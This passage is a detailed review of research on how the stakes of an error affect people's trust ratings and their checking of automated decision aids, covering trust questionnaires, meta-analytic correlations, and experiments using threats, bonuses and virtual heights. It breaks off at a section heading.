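Self-confidence matters because people who don't rely on an aid must often rely on themselves. Earlier researchers had proposed that people use automation when they trust it more than their own ability to do the job by hand. Patton tested this in three experiments on when people choose to switch an aid on. Switching an aid on is a different decision from checking it, but a trust rating alone may not predict either one.

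In the first experiment, about 150 students matched package codes while sending off trucks as they filled up. An aid could alert them when a truck was full, and it was right for 13 trucks out of 15. Harder package codes made the students perform worse and report a higher workload, but did not reduce their confidence in handling the trucks or make them more likely to switch the aid on. The students who never used the aid had far more confidence in themselves than trust in the aid, a gap that was much smaller among those who always used it.

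The other two experiments used a harder task. Participants had to work out from the movements of ships on a screen which one was following or hunting their own, and an aid could highlight the suspects. In the second experiment, people identified the ship and its behaviour correctly 26% of the time without the aid and 43% of the time with it. The people the aid helped most were not clearly more likely to switch it on. The correlation between use of the aid and trust minus self-confidence was not quite statistically significant (r = .27, p = .06, 50 participants).

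The third experiment, with 86 people, is the most useful for understanding how behaviour can change while trust stays the same. Participants turned on the aid 45% of the time with two other ships on the screen and 78% of the time with fifteen. People who rated the aid in both conditions gave it almost identical trust scores, averaging 3.20 and 3.21, but their self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43. With 28 ships, participants used the aid 83% of the time, not significantly more than with fifteen.

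Across the whole experiment, trust minus self-confidence correlated with use at .32, compared with .12 for trust alone. When Patton accounted for the number of ships, self-confidence still predicted use but trust did not. Even the stronger correlation explains only about a tenth of the variation in use.

Patton's results suggest that if higher stakes make people doubt themselves, they should rely on the aid more and check it less. People on the ramp did the opposite. One likely reason is that checking was easy, since they had practised the diagnosis by hand and each reading was plainly either normal or out of range. Self-confidence affects q in the inequality, because someone who doubts her own judgement expects her checks to expose fewer errors. On the ramp, q probably stayed near 1. Where checking takes skill, such as looking for a tumour on a scan, higher stakes could raise L but lower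 the person's estimate of q, so checking could rise or fall.

### Where trust is more than a probability

Treating trust as p leaves out part of what people mean by trust. A nervous passenger may know that a plane is very safe and still feel uneasy. Such feelings may also help explain why the decision aid on the ramp at first got lower trust ratings than the information aid, although both had been right every time.

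A trust rating is also usually about the aid in general, whereas the decision to check depends on the chance that the aid is right this time. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors rated their trust in a simulated AI after each of 30 diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. The stakes were held constant, so this is the pattern one would expect if trust is something like p. But the AI displayed its confidence in each diagnosis, which ranged from 50% to 95%. A doctor who trusted it overall could still have good reason to question a diagnosis given with 55% confidence.

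Trust ratings may also be too coarse to show the changes in p that matter most when the stakes are high. Suppose the shop owner thinks the program is right 99.5% of the time. Her expected loss is then only €0.50 even on the camera's label, so she has no reason to check it. If she starts to think the program is right 98% of the time, her expected loss rises to €2 and she should check. She might well rate the program 6 out of 7 both times. Similarly, people on the ramp could have become slightly less sure of the aid at 70 metres, enough to make them check but too little to show in their ratings.

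## What trust questionnaires measure and how well they predict behaviour

Trust ratings may also stay the same when the stakes rise because most of the questions are about the aid, not the consequences of an error. Researchers still often use these ratings to predict what people will do with an aid, and the predictions have generally been poor.

### How the standard questionnaire came about

The most widely used trust questionnaire has twelve items. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues described how they built it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), and the journal article that most people cite followed in 2000. They thought earlier questionnaires reflected each researcher's own theory of trust, so they started from ordinary words. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics judged which of 138 words were related to trust and wrote descriptions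 of trust, which supplied more words. Then 120 people rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or distrust. Finally, participants rated the similarity of pairs of words, and the researchers used these ratings to group the words into twelve clusters, one for each item.

The full word list includes "harm" and "loss", but not "risk", "danger" or "vulnerability". Most items in the finished questionnaire describe the machine or the person's feelings about it. People rate statements such as "I am confident in the system", "The system is reliable" and "The system is deceptive" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). One item, about whether the system's actions will have a harmful outcome, comes closer to risk, but no item is about how much the person would lose. The people on the ramp filled in an eleven-item German version of this questionnaire.

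Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, criticised how Jian and colleagues developed the items in their trust questionnaire. Participants had rated single words, but the items are whole statements, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements.

Jian and colleagues also concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, because words that people linked strongly to trust got low ratings for distrust, with correlations of about −.95. These correlations were calculated across words rather than people, so they show that an English word like "betray" suggests both distrust and a lack of trust. A person might still trust a machine in some ways and distrust it in others.

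*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people who watched videos of AI systems. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single score. On one index of fit, where .95 or more counts as good, the two-score version reached .952 and the single-score version .887, though another index was outside the usual limits for both. Scharowski and colleagues recommend always reporting both scores. Other researchers have also found two groups of items, but this could be simply because some items are worded negatively.

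This matters for the ramp experiment because the experimenters used a single total score. If someone became both more impressed by the aid and more wary of it at 70 metres, the two changes could cancel out in that total.

### Single questions and a shorter scale

The ramp experimenters also asked a single question about trust, as many researchers do. A single question takes seconds, so an experimenter can repeat it often without disturbing the task. However, as McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, researchers often write their own question without testing it, which makes results hard to compare between studies. Participants also decide for themselves what "trust" covers, so one may answer about the aid's accuracy and another about whether she would let it work unchecked.

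McGrath and colleagues propose a three-item version of the standard questionnaire, covering how confident people are in the AI, how reliable they find it and whether they feel able to trust it. They chose these items partly because they best represented the full questionnaire and partly because they correlated with people's intention to use the AI. The short version leaves out all the items about the system's integrity, which McGrath and colleagues take as a sign that people judge an AI mainly by its performance.

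Scores on the full questionnaire depend strongly on how good the machine is. When McGrath and colleagues described an AI that performed well or treated its users fairly, people rated it 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher than one that did not, which is a very large difference. McGrath and colleagues did not test whether the ratings also change with how serious an error would be.

### Trust in general and trust in a situation

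Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir proposed three types of trust in automation in 2015, which Patton summarises in her dissertation. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, whatever the context. Learned trust comes from experience with a particular system. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task, the person's mood, and the risks and benefits.

The bookkeeper may generally distrust software (low dispositional trust), but she has seen her program read thousands of invoices correctly (high learned trust). If the tax return makes her uneasy about using it today, her situational trust has fallen. So on Hoff and Bashir's account, higher stakes could lower trust itself, as well as change how people act on it.

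Whether a rating would show this depends on how the person understands the question. The statement "I can trust the system" could refer to today's job or the person's whole history with the program. According to Patton, few experimenters say which type of trust they measured. People who have just watched an aid get every diagnosis right probably answer largely from that experience, which is the same at any height.

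Scharowski and colleagues' videos give some idea of how much risk affects scores on the standard questionnaire. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the failing chatbot made mistakes such as calling 50 bigger than 5000.

People rated the car videos as riskier than the chatbot videos, with averages of 64 and 27 out of 100. The difference between car and chatbot accounted for 22% of the variation in risk ratings but, judging by the published F values, only about 0.3% of the variation in trust scores. Whether the AI worked or failed accounted for 45% of the variation in trust scores.

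The averages for each video make it less clear that risk has no effect on questionnaire scores. When the AI failed, trust was close to the bottom of the seven-point scale for both the chatbot (2.00) and the car (2.06), so risk could hardly have lowered it further. When the AI worked, trust was 4.57 for the chatbot and 4.10 for the car, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Distrust was also higher for the car. People may therefore trust a working AI a little less when more is at stake, but a car and a chatbot differ in many other ways, and the viewers had nothing to lose themselves.

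A trust questionnaire can deliberately include questions about risk. The one in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) has four parts, which cover perceived risk, feelings towards the AI, the AI's competence, and its benevolence and integrity. The total score may well change with the stakes, partly because some of the questions are about risk. To find out whether people's opinion of the AI has changed, a researcher would have to look at the other three parts separately.

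### Prison sentences and meal plans

Higher stakes did lower trust ratings in *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019). In the study, 320 people read two short descriptions of AI-assisted decisions, one about planning meals for a customer and the other about setting a prison sentence. The descriptions also varied in six other ways, such as whether a human had the final say and whether anyone could inspect how the AI reached its recommendation.

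Participants considered the prison sentence more serious than the meal plan, rating how stressful a bad outcome would be at 6.3 out of 7, compared with 3.7. Their ratings of the decision process, on a scale from 1 to 4, were as follows.

| Rating | Meal plan | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Technical competence | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Personal attachment (liking and confidence) | 2.4 | 1.9 |
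| Reliability | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The reliability items were about consistency, for example whether the process would always give the same recommendation under the same conditions. A process can be perfectly consistent both in planning dinners and in recommending prison sentences. Answers to the other items could depend more on the situation, because the competence items included whether AI was appropriate in this scenario and the trustworthiness items included whether the outcome would be fair. A person can reasonably answer those differently for a prison sentence than for a dinner plan without thinking that the AI makes more mistakes in sentencing.

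Some participants did cite the stakes as a reason. One found the meal planner trustworthy because "the worst that could happen is receiving a meal that you wouldn't enjoy". But many objections to AI in sentencing were that it would learn from biased court records, lack empathy or overlook special circumstances. These objections would apply however long the sentence was.

Ashoori and Weisz's result is good evidence that trust ratings can differ between a serious and a trivial use of AI, but weaker evidence that the stakes cause the difference. A cleaner test would keep the subject the same, for instance by comparing a meal plan for someone who dislikes nuts with one for someone who could die from eating them.

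This result may be compatible with the one from the ramp. Ashoori and Weisz's participants had never used the AI they were rating, so they had no learned trust and could judge only by the description, where the most striking fact was what the AI was used for. People on the ramp had been using the aid they rated, and it was the same aid at both heights. Stakes may affect trust ratings more when people know little else about a system, but these two studies differ in too many ways to show that.

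### Predicting intentions and predicting behaviour

Trust ratings strongly predict what people say they would do. McGrath and colleagues had participants read about an AI, rate their trust in it, and rate statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". For every AI in their first two studies, trust scores and a few other variables together explained more than 70% of the variation in these intentions. In the second study, the other variables alone explained 30% to 55%.

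A high figure is to be expected, because the same person answers both sets of questions within minutes, on similar seven-point scales, about an AI that she has only read about. Someone who gives a 6 for "I can trust the system" is unlikely to give a 2 for whether she would follow its advice. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions and call for studies of actual behaviour.

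For her dissertation, Patton collected studies that had measured both trust in automation, by questionnaire, and dependence on it, by what people did. Dependence could mean switching an aid on, following its alerts, or taking its silence to mean that nothing was wrong. The mean correlation between trust and dependence was .15. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other explains, so trust explained about 2% of the variation in dependence.

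A correlation of .15 is weak. Of two participants picked at random, the more trusting one would depend more on the aid about 55% of the time, assuming both measures follow a normal distribution, compared with 50% if the correlation were zero.

Patton's discussion gives the average correlation as .13, but the 25 correlations in her table average .15. Weighting them by number of participants raises the average only to about .16. These averages are probably slightly too high, because one study reported a significant correlation for one behaviour but gave no figure for a non-significant one.

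The individual correlations range from −.23 to .71, but both extremes come from very small samples. The .71 comes from six people, and a 95% confidence interval for it would run from about −.24 to .97. Among samples of at least 58 people, the correlations still range from −.22 to .45. Chance would rarely produce such a wide gap between samples of that size, so the link between trust and dependence probably varies from task to task.

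Noisy measurement can also weaken a correlation. According to a standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Scharowski and colleagues put the reliability of the trust items at about .94. If the reliability of the behavioural measure were only .5, the true correlation behind an observed .15 would be

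0.15 ÷ √(0.94 × 0.5) ≈ 0.22.

That is still only about 5% of the variation, so noise in the measures can't be the main reason the correlation is so low.

A better explanation is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could lose by not checking. Two people who trust an aid equally will behave differently if one of them finds checking more tiresome or has more to lose. Hoff and Bashir suggest that trust and reliance are also less closely related when people can't tell how much the automation is helping them, or when they have little freedom to decide, as with the information aid on the ramp.

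A questionnaire about the specific advice someone has just received may predict behaviour better. In *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025) gave 385 people in the UK advice from an AI about what to do in a case of illness. Scores on their new trust questionnaire correlated at .37 with reliance on the advice, which means they accounted for about 14% of the variation in reliance, several times as much as in Patton's review. In the journal version of July 2026, they report that their questionnaire was more closely associated with reliance than existing general questionnaires were.

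This fits a long-standing idea in social psychology that an attitude predicts behaviour best when both are about the same thing. Trust in a particular piece of advice is closer to the decision to follow that advice than trust in the whole system is. But the .37 comes from one scenario in the study that developed the questionnaire, so it may be lower elsewhere. It also leaves most of the variation in reliance unexplained.

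### Glancing at a display and opening a reading

Patton averaged the correlations for monitoring separately. Monitoring means looking at the automation or the information behind it, and researchers often measure it with eye tracking. The average correlation between trust and eye-movement monitoring was −.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

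That average rests on very little evidence. It gives equal weight to three correlations from two studies. A study of 35 people contributed two, −.25 for dispositional trust and −.27 for situational trust, and a study of six people contributed the third, −.41. Weighting the correlations by the number of people weakens the average to −.27, and a correlation of that size among 35 people is not significantly different from zero.

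*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of three experiments in which people monitored an automated task. It distinguished trust in what the automation does (performance), in how it works (process) and in why someone built it (purpose). People with more performance-based trust looked at the automated task less often, but the other two kinds of trust showed no such relationship. How often someone needs to look depends mostly on how likely the automation is to fail, and performance-based trust is the closest of the three to a judgement of that. A questionnaire that combines all three kinds into one score may therefore hide part of the relationship.

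Patton left a study by Pak and colleagues out of her average for monitoring because it measured a different behaviour, information-seeking. People could click to see more information before they accepted or rejected an aid's suggestion. Patton calls this "peeking". Among the 45 participants, those who trusted the aid more peeked more, with a correlation of .35. Including this study would have changed the average from −.31 to −.14.

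Patton's explanation is that clicking takes more effort than glancing. A glance at a display takes a moment and is enough to see whether everything looks normal. After a click, the person has to read the new information, understand it and combine it with what she already knows. This explains why a small loss of confidence might produce extra glances without extra clicks, but not why trusting people would click more.

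One possible explanation is that peeking increases trust. If an aid is usually right, people who look at the information behind its advice will see that it is right, and may trust it more than people who never look. Another is that conscientious people make more use of both the aid and the extra information. A single correlation is not enough to tell which explanation is correct, or whether the result would hold up with more than 45 people.

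Checking on the ramp was much more like peeking than glancing, because people had to open each reading and compare it with a key. The correlation of −.31 is therefore a poor guide to how trust and information sampling would be related there. Tracking people's eyes while they worked at height might show a different relationship with trust than counting the readings they opened.

### Seventeen pilots and a choice of rides

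Most studies of trust in automation use students or people recruited online. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators handled four tasks at once on a computer. They could hand any task to an automated aid whenever they liked, or accept help when a prompt offered it. The aid was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

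The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology before the trials, and the standard trust questionnaire after each trial. Neither questionnaire predicted how long they left the automation on (all p > .48), or whether they switched it on themselves or accepted a prompt (lowest p = .386).

Use of the aid did vary with the task and the workload. Aviators had 68 opportunities to use it for each task, one per aviator in each trial. They switched it on without a prompt in 59 of these for managing resources, 51 for tracking a target, 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring the system. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier. Their trust ratings could not have predicted the differences between tasks, because after each trial they gave one set of ratings for the automation as a whole.

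Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between belief and behaviour, but their result, from 17 people, is compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one. With a sample that size, a simple correlation has to reach about .48 to be statistically significant. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true correlation would have to be about .63, higher than all but one of those in Patton's review. Having the same chance of detecting a correlation of .15 would require about 350 people. These numbers are only a rough guide, because Ranes and colleagues used more complex models with several measurements per person. They list the small sample among the study's limitations.

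The aviators also used the aid about equally often whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough. Five minutes may also have been too short to notice the difference. If the aid's reliability hardly affected how often the aviators used it, it is less surprising that their opinion of the aid hardly did either.

In *Does Trust Even Matter?*, a University of Maine study, Fink, Brown and colleagues (2025) found a larger mismatch between stated trust and behaviour. They surveyed 444 people about self-driving vehicles and grouped them by high, moderate or low trust. Later, 72 of them came to the laboratory and had to choose between riding in a self-driving vehicle and riding with a human driver. Regardless of their trust level, 97% chose the self-driving vehicle, even though people in the survey had trusted human drivers more.

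This shows that people can choose automation even when their trust in it is low. It is much weaker evidence about how well trust predicts behaviour in general, because almost everyone made the same choice. If 97% of 72 people chose the self-driving vehicle, only two chose the human driver, which leaves almost no difference in behaviour for a questionnaire to explain. A more demanding choice, such as how much extra someone would pay for a human driver, might have separated people who trusted the automation from those who didn't.

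Fink and colleagues think curiosity and the immediate circumstances outweighed trust. Many people would like to try a self-driving vehicle once, and may assume that a university would not let them do anything very dangerous. Someone could choose to try one for these reasons and still refuse to let it take her children to school.

### Differences between people and differences between conditions

Two claims about trust and behaviour are easy to confuse, but either can be true when the other is false. The first is that trusting people do not reliably depend on automation more than distrustful people do. The second is that a change in conditions, such as higher stakes, can change people's behaviour without changing their trust.

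Suppose three bookkeepers each use the invoice program on forty invoices for a coffee fund and then on forty for a tax return.

| Bookkeeper | Trust rating, both times | Scans opened, coffee fund | Scans opened, tax return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 25 |
| Ben | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Carla | 4 | 15 | 35 |

Within each job, trust perfectly predicts checking, because bookkeepers who trust the program more rely on it more and open fewer scans. The higher stakes of the tax return lead all three bookkeepers to open twenty more scans, but none of them changes their trust rating.

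Trust and behaviour can also change together even when people who trust a program more don't depend on it more than others do. Suppose three other bookkeepers rate the program 4, 5 and 6, and open 10, 15 and 10 scans, so their ratings and their checking are uncorrelated. Then the program gets a better camera, and each bookkeeper raises their rating by a point and opens five fewer scans.

Patton's correlation of .15 and the aviators' result for general trust both concern differences between people, whereas the ramp experiment concerns differences between conditions. A low correlation between people therefore does not confirm that height left trust unchanged, and a correlation of .8 would not have cast doubt on the ramp result.

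Most of the evidence on differences between conditions comes from experiments that varied an aid's reliability. Patton found that trust and dependence usually rose together when reliability rose, and some researchers have argued that reliability affects behaviour partly by changing trust. In a journal version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024), Patton and Wickens add that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

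The mail-order shop example suggests why trust might change faster than checking. If the owner's estimate of the program's accuracy rises from 95% to 98%, she may well give it a higher trust rating. But she will still check cameras and skip T-shirts, because both figures lie between her thresholds of 90% and 99%. A change in the stakes moves those thresholds rather than her estimate.

People can check a system more while giving it the same trust rating without being confused or dishonest. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use generative AI, makes the related point that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgement. Good judgement depends on whether trust follows the evidence about the system and whether the person's actions suit the risk of the task.

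There is much less evidence about factors other than reliability. Patton looked for experiments that varied workload and measured both trust and dependence, but most of the reports included too little data for her to calculate how the two changed together. In one of these experiments, by Chien and colleagues, people trusted the aid and complied with it more when they were busier, but they relied on it most when they were less busy. A single trust rating could not have predicted both behaviours, because they changed in opposite directions.

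## Ways to give laboratory errors a consequence

There is little evidence on how stakes affect trust and behaviour, partly because researchers can't ethically let people get hurt. Hösterey points out that participants in many automation experiments lose nothing when they follow a wrong recommendation. Much like the student who labels birds for a flat fee, they aren't vulnerable, and vulnerability is part of the definition of trust.

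Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, make a similar complaint about research on robots. Ethics boards limit the risks that experimenters can use, so most experimenters use small amounts of money instead. Wagner and colleagues found that these often fail to make people think about risk at all.

### Four kinds of consequence

Experimenters have mostly used four methods to raise the stakes.

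| Method | What the participant can lose | How believable it is | When the loss comes | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | Nothing real, though someone in the story may come to harm | Depends on the participant's imagination | After each decision or at the end | None, if participants know it is fiction |
| Longer or repeated session | Time | Good, unless participants suspect a bluff | Usually at the end | Yes, if the experimenter doesn't mean to carry out the threat |
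| Performance pay | Money, usually part of a bonus | Very good, but the sums are small | After each decision or at the end | None |
| Simulated bodily danger | Nothing real, but the experience can be frightening | Participants know it is unreal but react anyway | After each decision | None |

It matters when the loss comes, because people decide whether to check an aid one case at a time. Suppose a participant responds to 40 alarms and has to repeat the 40-minute session if she does badly. If each mistake adds 2.5 percentage points to her chance of having to repeat it, the expected loss from one mistake is

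0.025 × 40 minutes = 1 minute.

If a participant thinks she has already done well enough to pass, or has no hope of passing, another mistake has no consequence for her. Adding one minute to the session for every mistake would give each decision a definite consequence. It would also be honest, as long as the experimenter really kept her for the extra minutes.

Real money does not always motivate people more than an imagined scenario. Wagner and colleagues asked people recruited online to find their way out of a virtual maze, with the option of following a robot guide. In one version, participants received about $2 and could earn up to $1 more by getting out quickly. In another, they received $1 and no bonus, but the experimenters told them to imagine an emergency that they would survive only if they found the exit in time.

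After the robot had guided people badly once, the share who chose to follow it fell by 50% in the emergency version and by 30% in the bonus version. People in the bonus version reported less trust after a bad experience, but many followed the robot again because they thought a poor guide was better than none. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the survival of a simulated character motivated people more than the money did. However, the bonus shrank gradually, while survival was all or nothing, so the difference may have been due more to how suddenly the loss came than to the kind of loss.

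A bonus can also work well, as the larger one did in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues. That bonus depended on each answer separately, so participants could easily see what a mistake would cost.

Cover stories about attacks on a military route or hazards on a road are free and harmless, but participants have to care about something they know isn't happening. An experimenter can make the danger more convincing by hiding that it is staged. Wagner and colleagues did this by filling a corridor with harmless artificial smoke and setting off the fire alarms while a participant sat reading in a nearby room. Several participants still explained the danger away as part of the experiment, and others said they had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Deceiving people this thoroughly also needs a strong justification.

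### A threat that people noticed

In an experiment published in 2020, Sato, Yamani and colleagues at Old Dominion University tested the threat of having to repeat the session. They were following up a finding by Karpinsky and colleagues that people with a harder second task trusted an aid less and looked at it less. Those people may have neglected the aid because nothing would happen to them if they did badly. If so, adding a consequence should make people pay more attention to the aid, and their trust should fall less.

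Forty people used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a drifting circle inside a square with a joystick, as if keeping an aircraft on course, while also watching four engine gauges. An alarm helped them watch the gauges by lighting up a red box when it detected a fault. It never missed a fault, but only 14 of the 20 alarms in each 20-minute block were correct, which made it 70% reliable.

Everyone completed one block with an easier tracking task and one with a harder one. The experimenters told a randomly chosen group that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly, but never carried out the threat. Chancey and colleagues had earlier made a similar threat, of a longer session.

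Participants noticed the threat. On a risk questionnaire scored from 5 to 60, the threatened group averaged 44.4 and the other group 30.0, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. But the threat had no clear overall effect on trust, on how long people looked at the gauges, or on how fast and accurately they responded to the alarm. The only sign of an effect was on the part of the trust questionnaire about how well the alarm performed.

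| Average trust in the alarm's performance | Easier tracking | Harder tracking |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Threat of repeating the experiment | 45.2 | 48.5 |

Sato, Yamani and colleagues analysed their results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 means the data are five times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none, and a factor of 1/5 means the reverse. By the usual convention, a factor between 1/3 and 3 is weak evidence. The interaction in the table, which tests whether harder tracking affected trust differently in the two groups, had a Bayes factor of 4.6.

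The experimenters have only thin evidence for their conclusion that people trust an imperfect aid more when they are busy and face a consequence. In the threatened group, the rise in trust from easier to harder tracking had a Bayes factor of only 1.9. It is also doubtful that the harder task made people busier, because they rated their workload almost the same in both blocks, at 49.8 and 51.7 on a scale from 6 to 126. However, they looked back from the gauges to the tracking task somewhat more often when tracking was harder, which the experimenters take as a sign that the extra difficulty had some effect.

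The data only slightly favour the idea that the threat had no overall effect on trust in the alarm's performance or on errors, with Bayes factors between 1/1.4 and 1/2.2. The eye tracker failed for two people, which left 19 in each group. With groups that small, a conventional test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.9 standard deviations.

Still, the threat changed people's ratings of risk by much more than that, without visibly changing what they did. People can notice a consequence that is too weak to affect their behaviour. The participants filled in the risk questionnaire before the two main blocks began, so a high score may mean little more than that they had understood the instructions. After forty minutes of tracking, they may have stopped thinking about the threat.

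The threat also covered the whole job, including the tracking task, where the alarm was no help. A participant who wanted to go home on time could have watched the gauges more closely or concentrated on keeping the circle in the square. If some did one and some did the other, the average would hardly change.

### Testing the virtual height

The ramp in Hoesterey and Onnasch's virtual world avoids some of these problems, because a wrong alloy can lead to a fall within seconds. In *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research* (2021), they first tested whether height made people feel at risk. Working higher up had medium to large effects on both participants' reports and more objective measures.

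Their later experiment, with the two aids, measured both how much risk people felt and how much they checked. At 70 metres, the average rating of how risky the ramp felt rose by about 1.0 standard deviation of the individual changes in rating between heights. Scores on the longer risk questionnaire rose by about 0.6 in the same units, and checking rose by about 0.34, or roughly 0.6 among people with the decision aid.

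A virtual fall may be a stronger consequence than a repeated session, but the ramp experiment was also much better at detecting small effects. It compared each of 65 people with themselves at another height, whereas Sato, Yamani and colleagues compared two separate groups of 19 people. An experimenter can easily change someone's height between blocks, but it is harder to withdraw a threat and then make it again.

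Height has limits as a way of varying risk. According to the review *Acrophobia and visual height intolerance* (2020), most people's fear on a real building levelled off at about 20 metres and was no greater at 50 or 100. In virtual reality, people swayed more and stiffened their muscles more as they went higher, but again only up to about 20 metres. A ramp at 70 metres is therefore probably not much more frightening than one at 20. To test whether checking rises steadily with risk, an experimenter would need to add heights below 20 metres, perhaps 5 and 10.

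People also get used to heights. Felt risk on the ramp declined over the session, and *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation* (Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Its 160 participants took a virtual lift 15 times to a plank several hundred feet up, and each time had 20 seconds to do whatever they liked. Over the trials they became less anxious and less excited, and walked further out. Those whose anxiety faded faster tended to become bolder faster.

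On the ramp, by contrast, checking at 70 metres held up fairly well. This may be because people on the ramp had to walk out anyway, and were only deciding whether to open a few more readings first. On the plank, people were deciding whether to expose themselves to the drop, so their anxiety bore directly on the decision.

### Separating the parts of risk

Even a strong manipulation is hard to interpret if it changes several kinds of risk at once. *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* (Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker, 2022) argues that researchers should distinguish between perceived situational risk, perceived relational risk and risk-taking propensity. Situational risk comes from the circumstances, such as the drop below the ramp. Relational risk comes from depending on this particular aid. Risk-taking propensity is a person's general readiness to take chances.

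Stuck and colleagues conclude from the few studies available that situational risk affects how much people depend on automation, and that relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust. Similarly, on the ramp, height changed how much people checked without detectably changing their trust. In the driving experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, the swerving car raised relational risk as well, and trust fell.

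Part of the link between relational risk and trust may be a matter of definition, since someone who thinks it is risky to depend on a program has more or less said that she doesn't trust it. A manipulation check should therefore not mix the two kinds of risk. A participant might give "Walking over the ramp felt risky" a high rating because she is thinking about the drop, or because she suspects that the aid has picked the wrong alloy. Separate questions about how bad a fall would be and how likely the aid is to cause one would remove the ambiguity.

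Stuck developed questionnaires for situational and relational risk in her doctoral thesis. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (Molan, McCurry and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire about how dangerous a robot seems. It might be useful for checking that a change in the surroundings has not made the robot itself look more dangerous.

When an experiment compares different people, differences in their willingness to take risks can hide an effect. Wagner and colleagues regret not measuring their participants' attitudes to risk beforehand, and suggest matching the measure to the kind of loss involved. A rich person may gamble happily with money and still avoid emotional risks. In Haj-Ali and colleagues' plank experiment, people who said they were more afraid of heights in real life walked less far, although their reported fear explained only about 9% of the variation in distance.

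### Knowing that the drop is not real

Everyone on the ramp knew they were standing on a laboratory floor, so they might have checked more at 70 metres only because they were playing along, or taken risks there that they would never take on a real ramp.

People in virtual reality react to things they know are unreal. *Eliciting real cravings with virtual food* (2023), which explains this idea for research on eating, describes two illusions that persist despite this knowledge: the feeling of being in the virtual place and the feeling that the events there are really happening.

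Bodily reactions are harder to fake than ratings. In *The Effects of Virtual Height Exposure on Postural Control and Psychophysiological Stress* (2022), 42 people stood on a virtual open-air lift that rose as high as 40 metres. They became more distressed, their hearts beat faster and the electrical activity of their skin increased, especially if they were afraid of heights. The headset itself does not seem to be the cause, because *Visual feedback-dependent modulation of arousal, postural control, and muscle stretch reflexes* (2023) reports no difference in skin conductance between real and virtual surroundings at ground level, but an increase at a virtual height.

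People's movements change as well. *Viewing mock crimes in virtual reality increases presence without impacting memory* (2025) cites an experiment by Kisker and colleagues in which people walked more slowly at a virtual height than at ground level.

*The reality of virtual reality* (Schöne, Kisker and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct comparison with a real height. The researchers sent 25 people up to 33 metres in the basket of a fire engine. Another 24 experienced the ride through a headset, in a replica of the basket with wind and an unsteady floor, and 25 watched it on a large flat screen. Two of the three kinds of brain activity measured were very similar in the real and virtual rides, both on the way up and at the top, and differed from those in the screen group. Changes in heart rhythm were mostly similar too.

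This is good evidence that the brain processes a virtual height much like a real one, but weaker evidence about danger. People on the real ride had a firefighter beside them, and Schöne and colleagues conclude that participants found the ride thrilling but safe. Heart measurements at the top suggested relaxation rather than stress in both the real and virtual baskets. People on the real ride also rated it as more real than the headset group rated theirs.

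Some people have little fear of virtual heights. Eight of the 159 people in Haj-Ali and colleagues' analysis took the greatest risk on their first trial, either by walking the full length of the plank or by stepping off it. Far fewer students would probably do that several hundred feet above a real street.

A participant can also react to a drop without caring about a mistake. A racing heart shows that she has noticed how high up she is, but the height gives her a reason to check the aid only if she takes seriously the idea that a wrong alloy will break the ramp. Bodily measurements alone can't show whether she does.

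A virtual fall also does not represent every kind of serious consequence. It simulates an injury to oneself, which is relevant to a pilot or a technician on a mast. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis endangers somebody else, and a bookkeeper risks a fine. People may weigh these losses differently, so an effect of virtual height does not establish how stakes affect behaviour in general.

Ethics limits how far experimenters can answer the objection by making the danger more convincing. Hoesterey and Onnasch did not want people to feel extreme risk, because that could have been unethical. They warned people about the virtual falls in the invitation, excluded anyone who met the criterion for a diagnosis of fear of heights, and encouraged participants to take off the headset if they felt uncomfortable. These precautions probably make the measured effect smaller, since the people most frightened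 by heights don't take part.

### What a sound manipulation has to show

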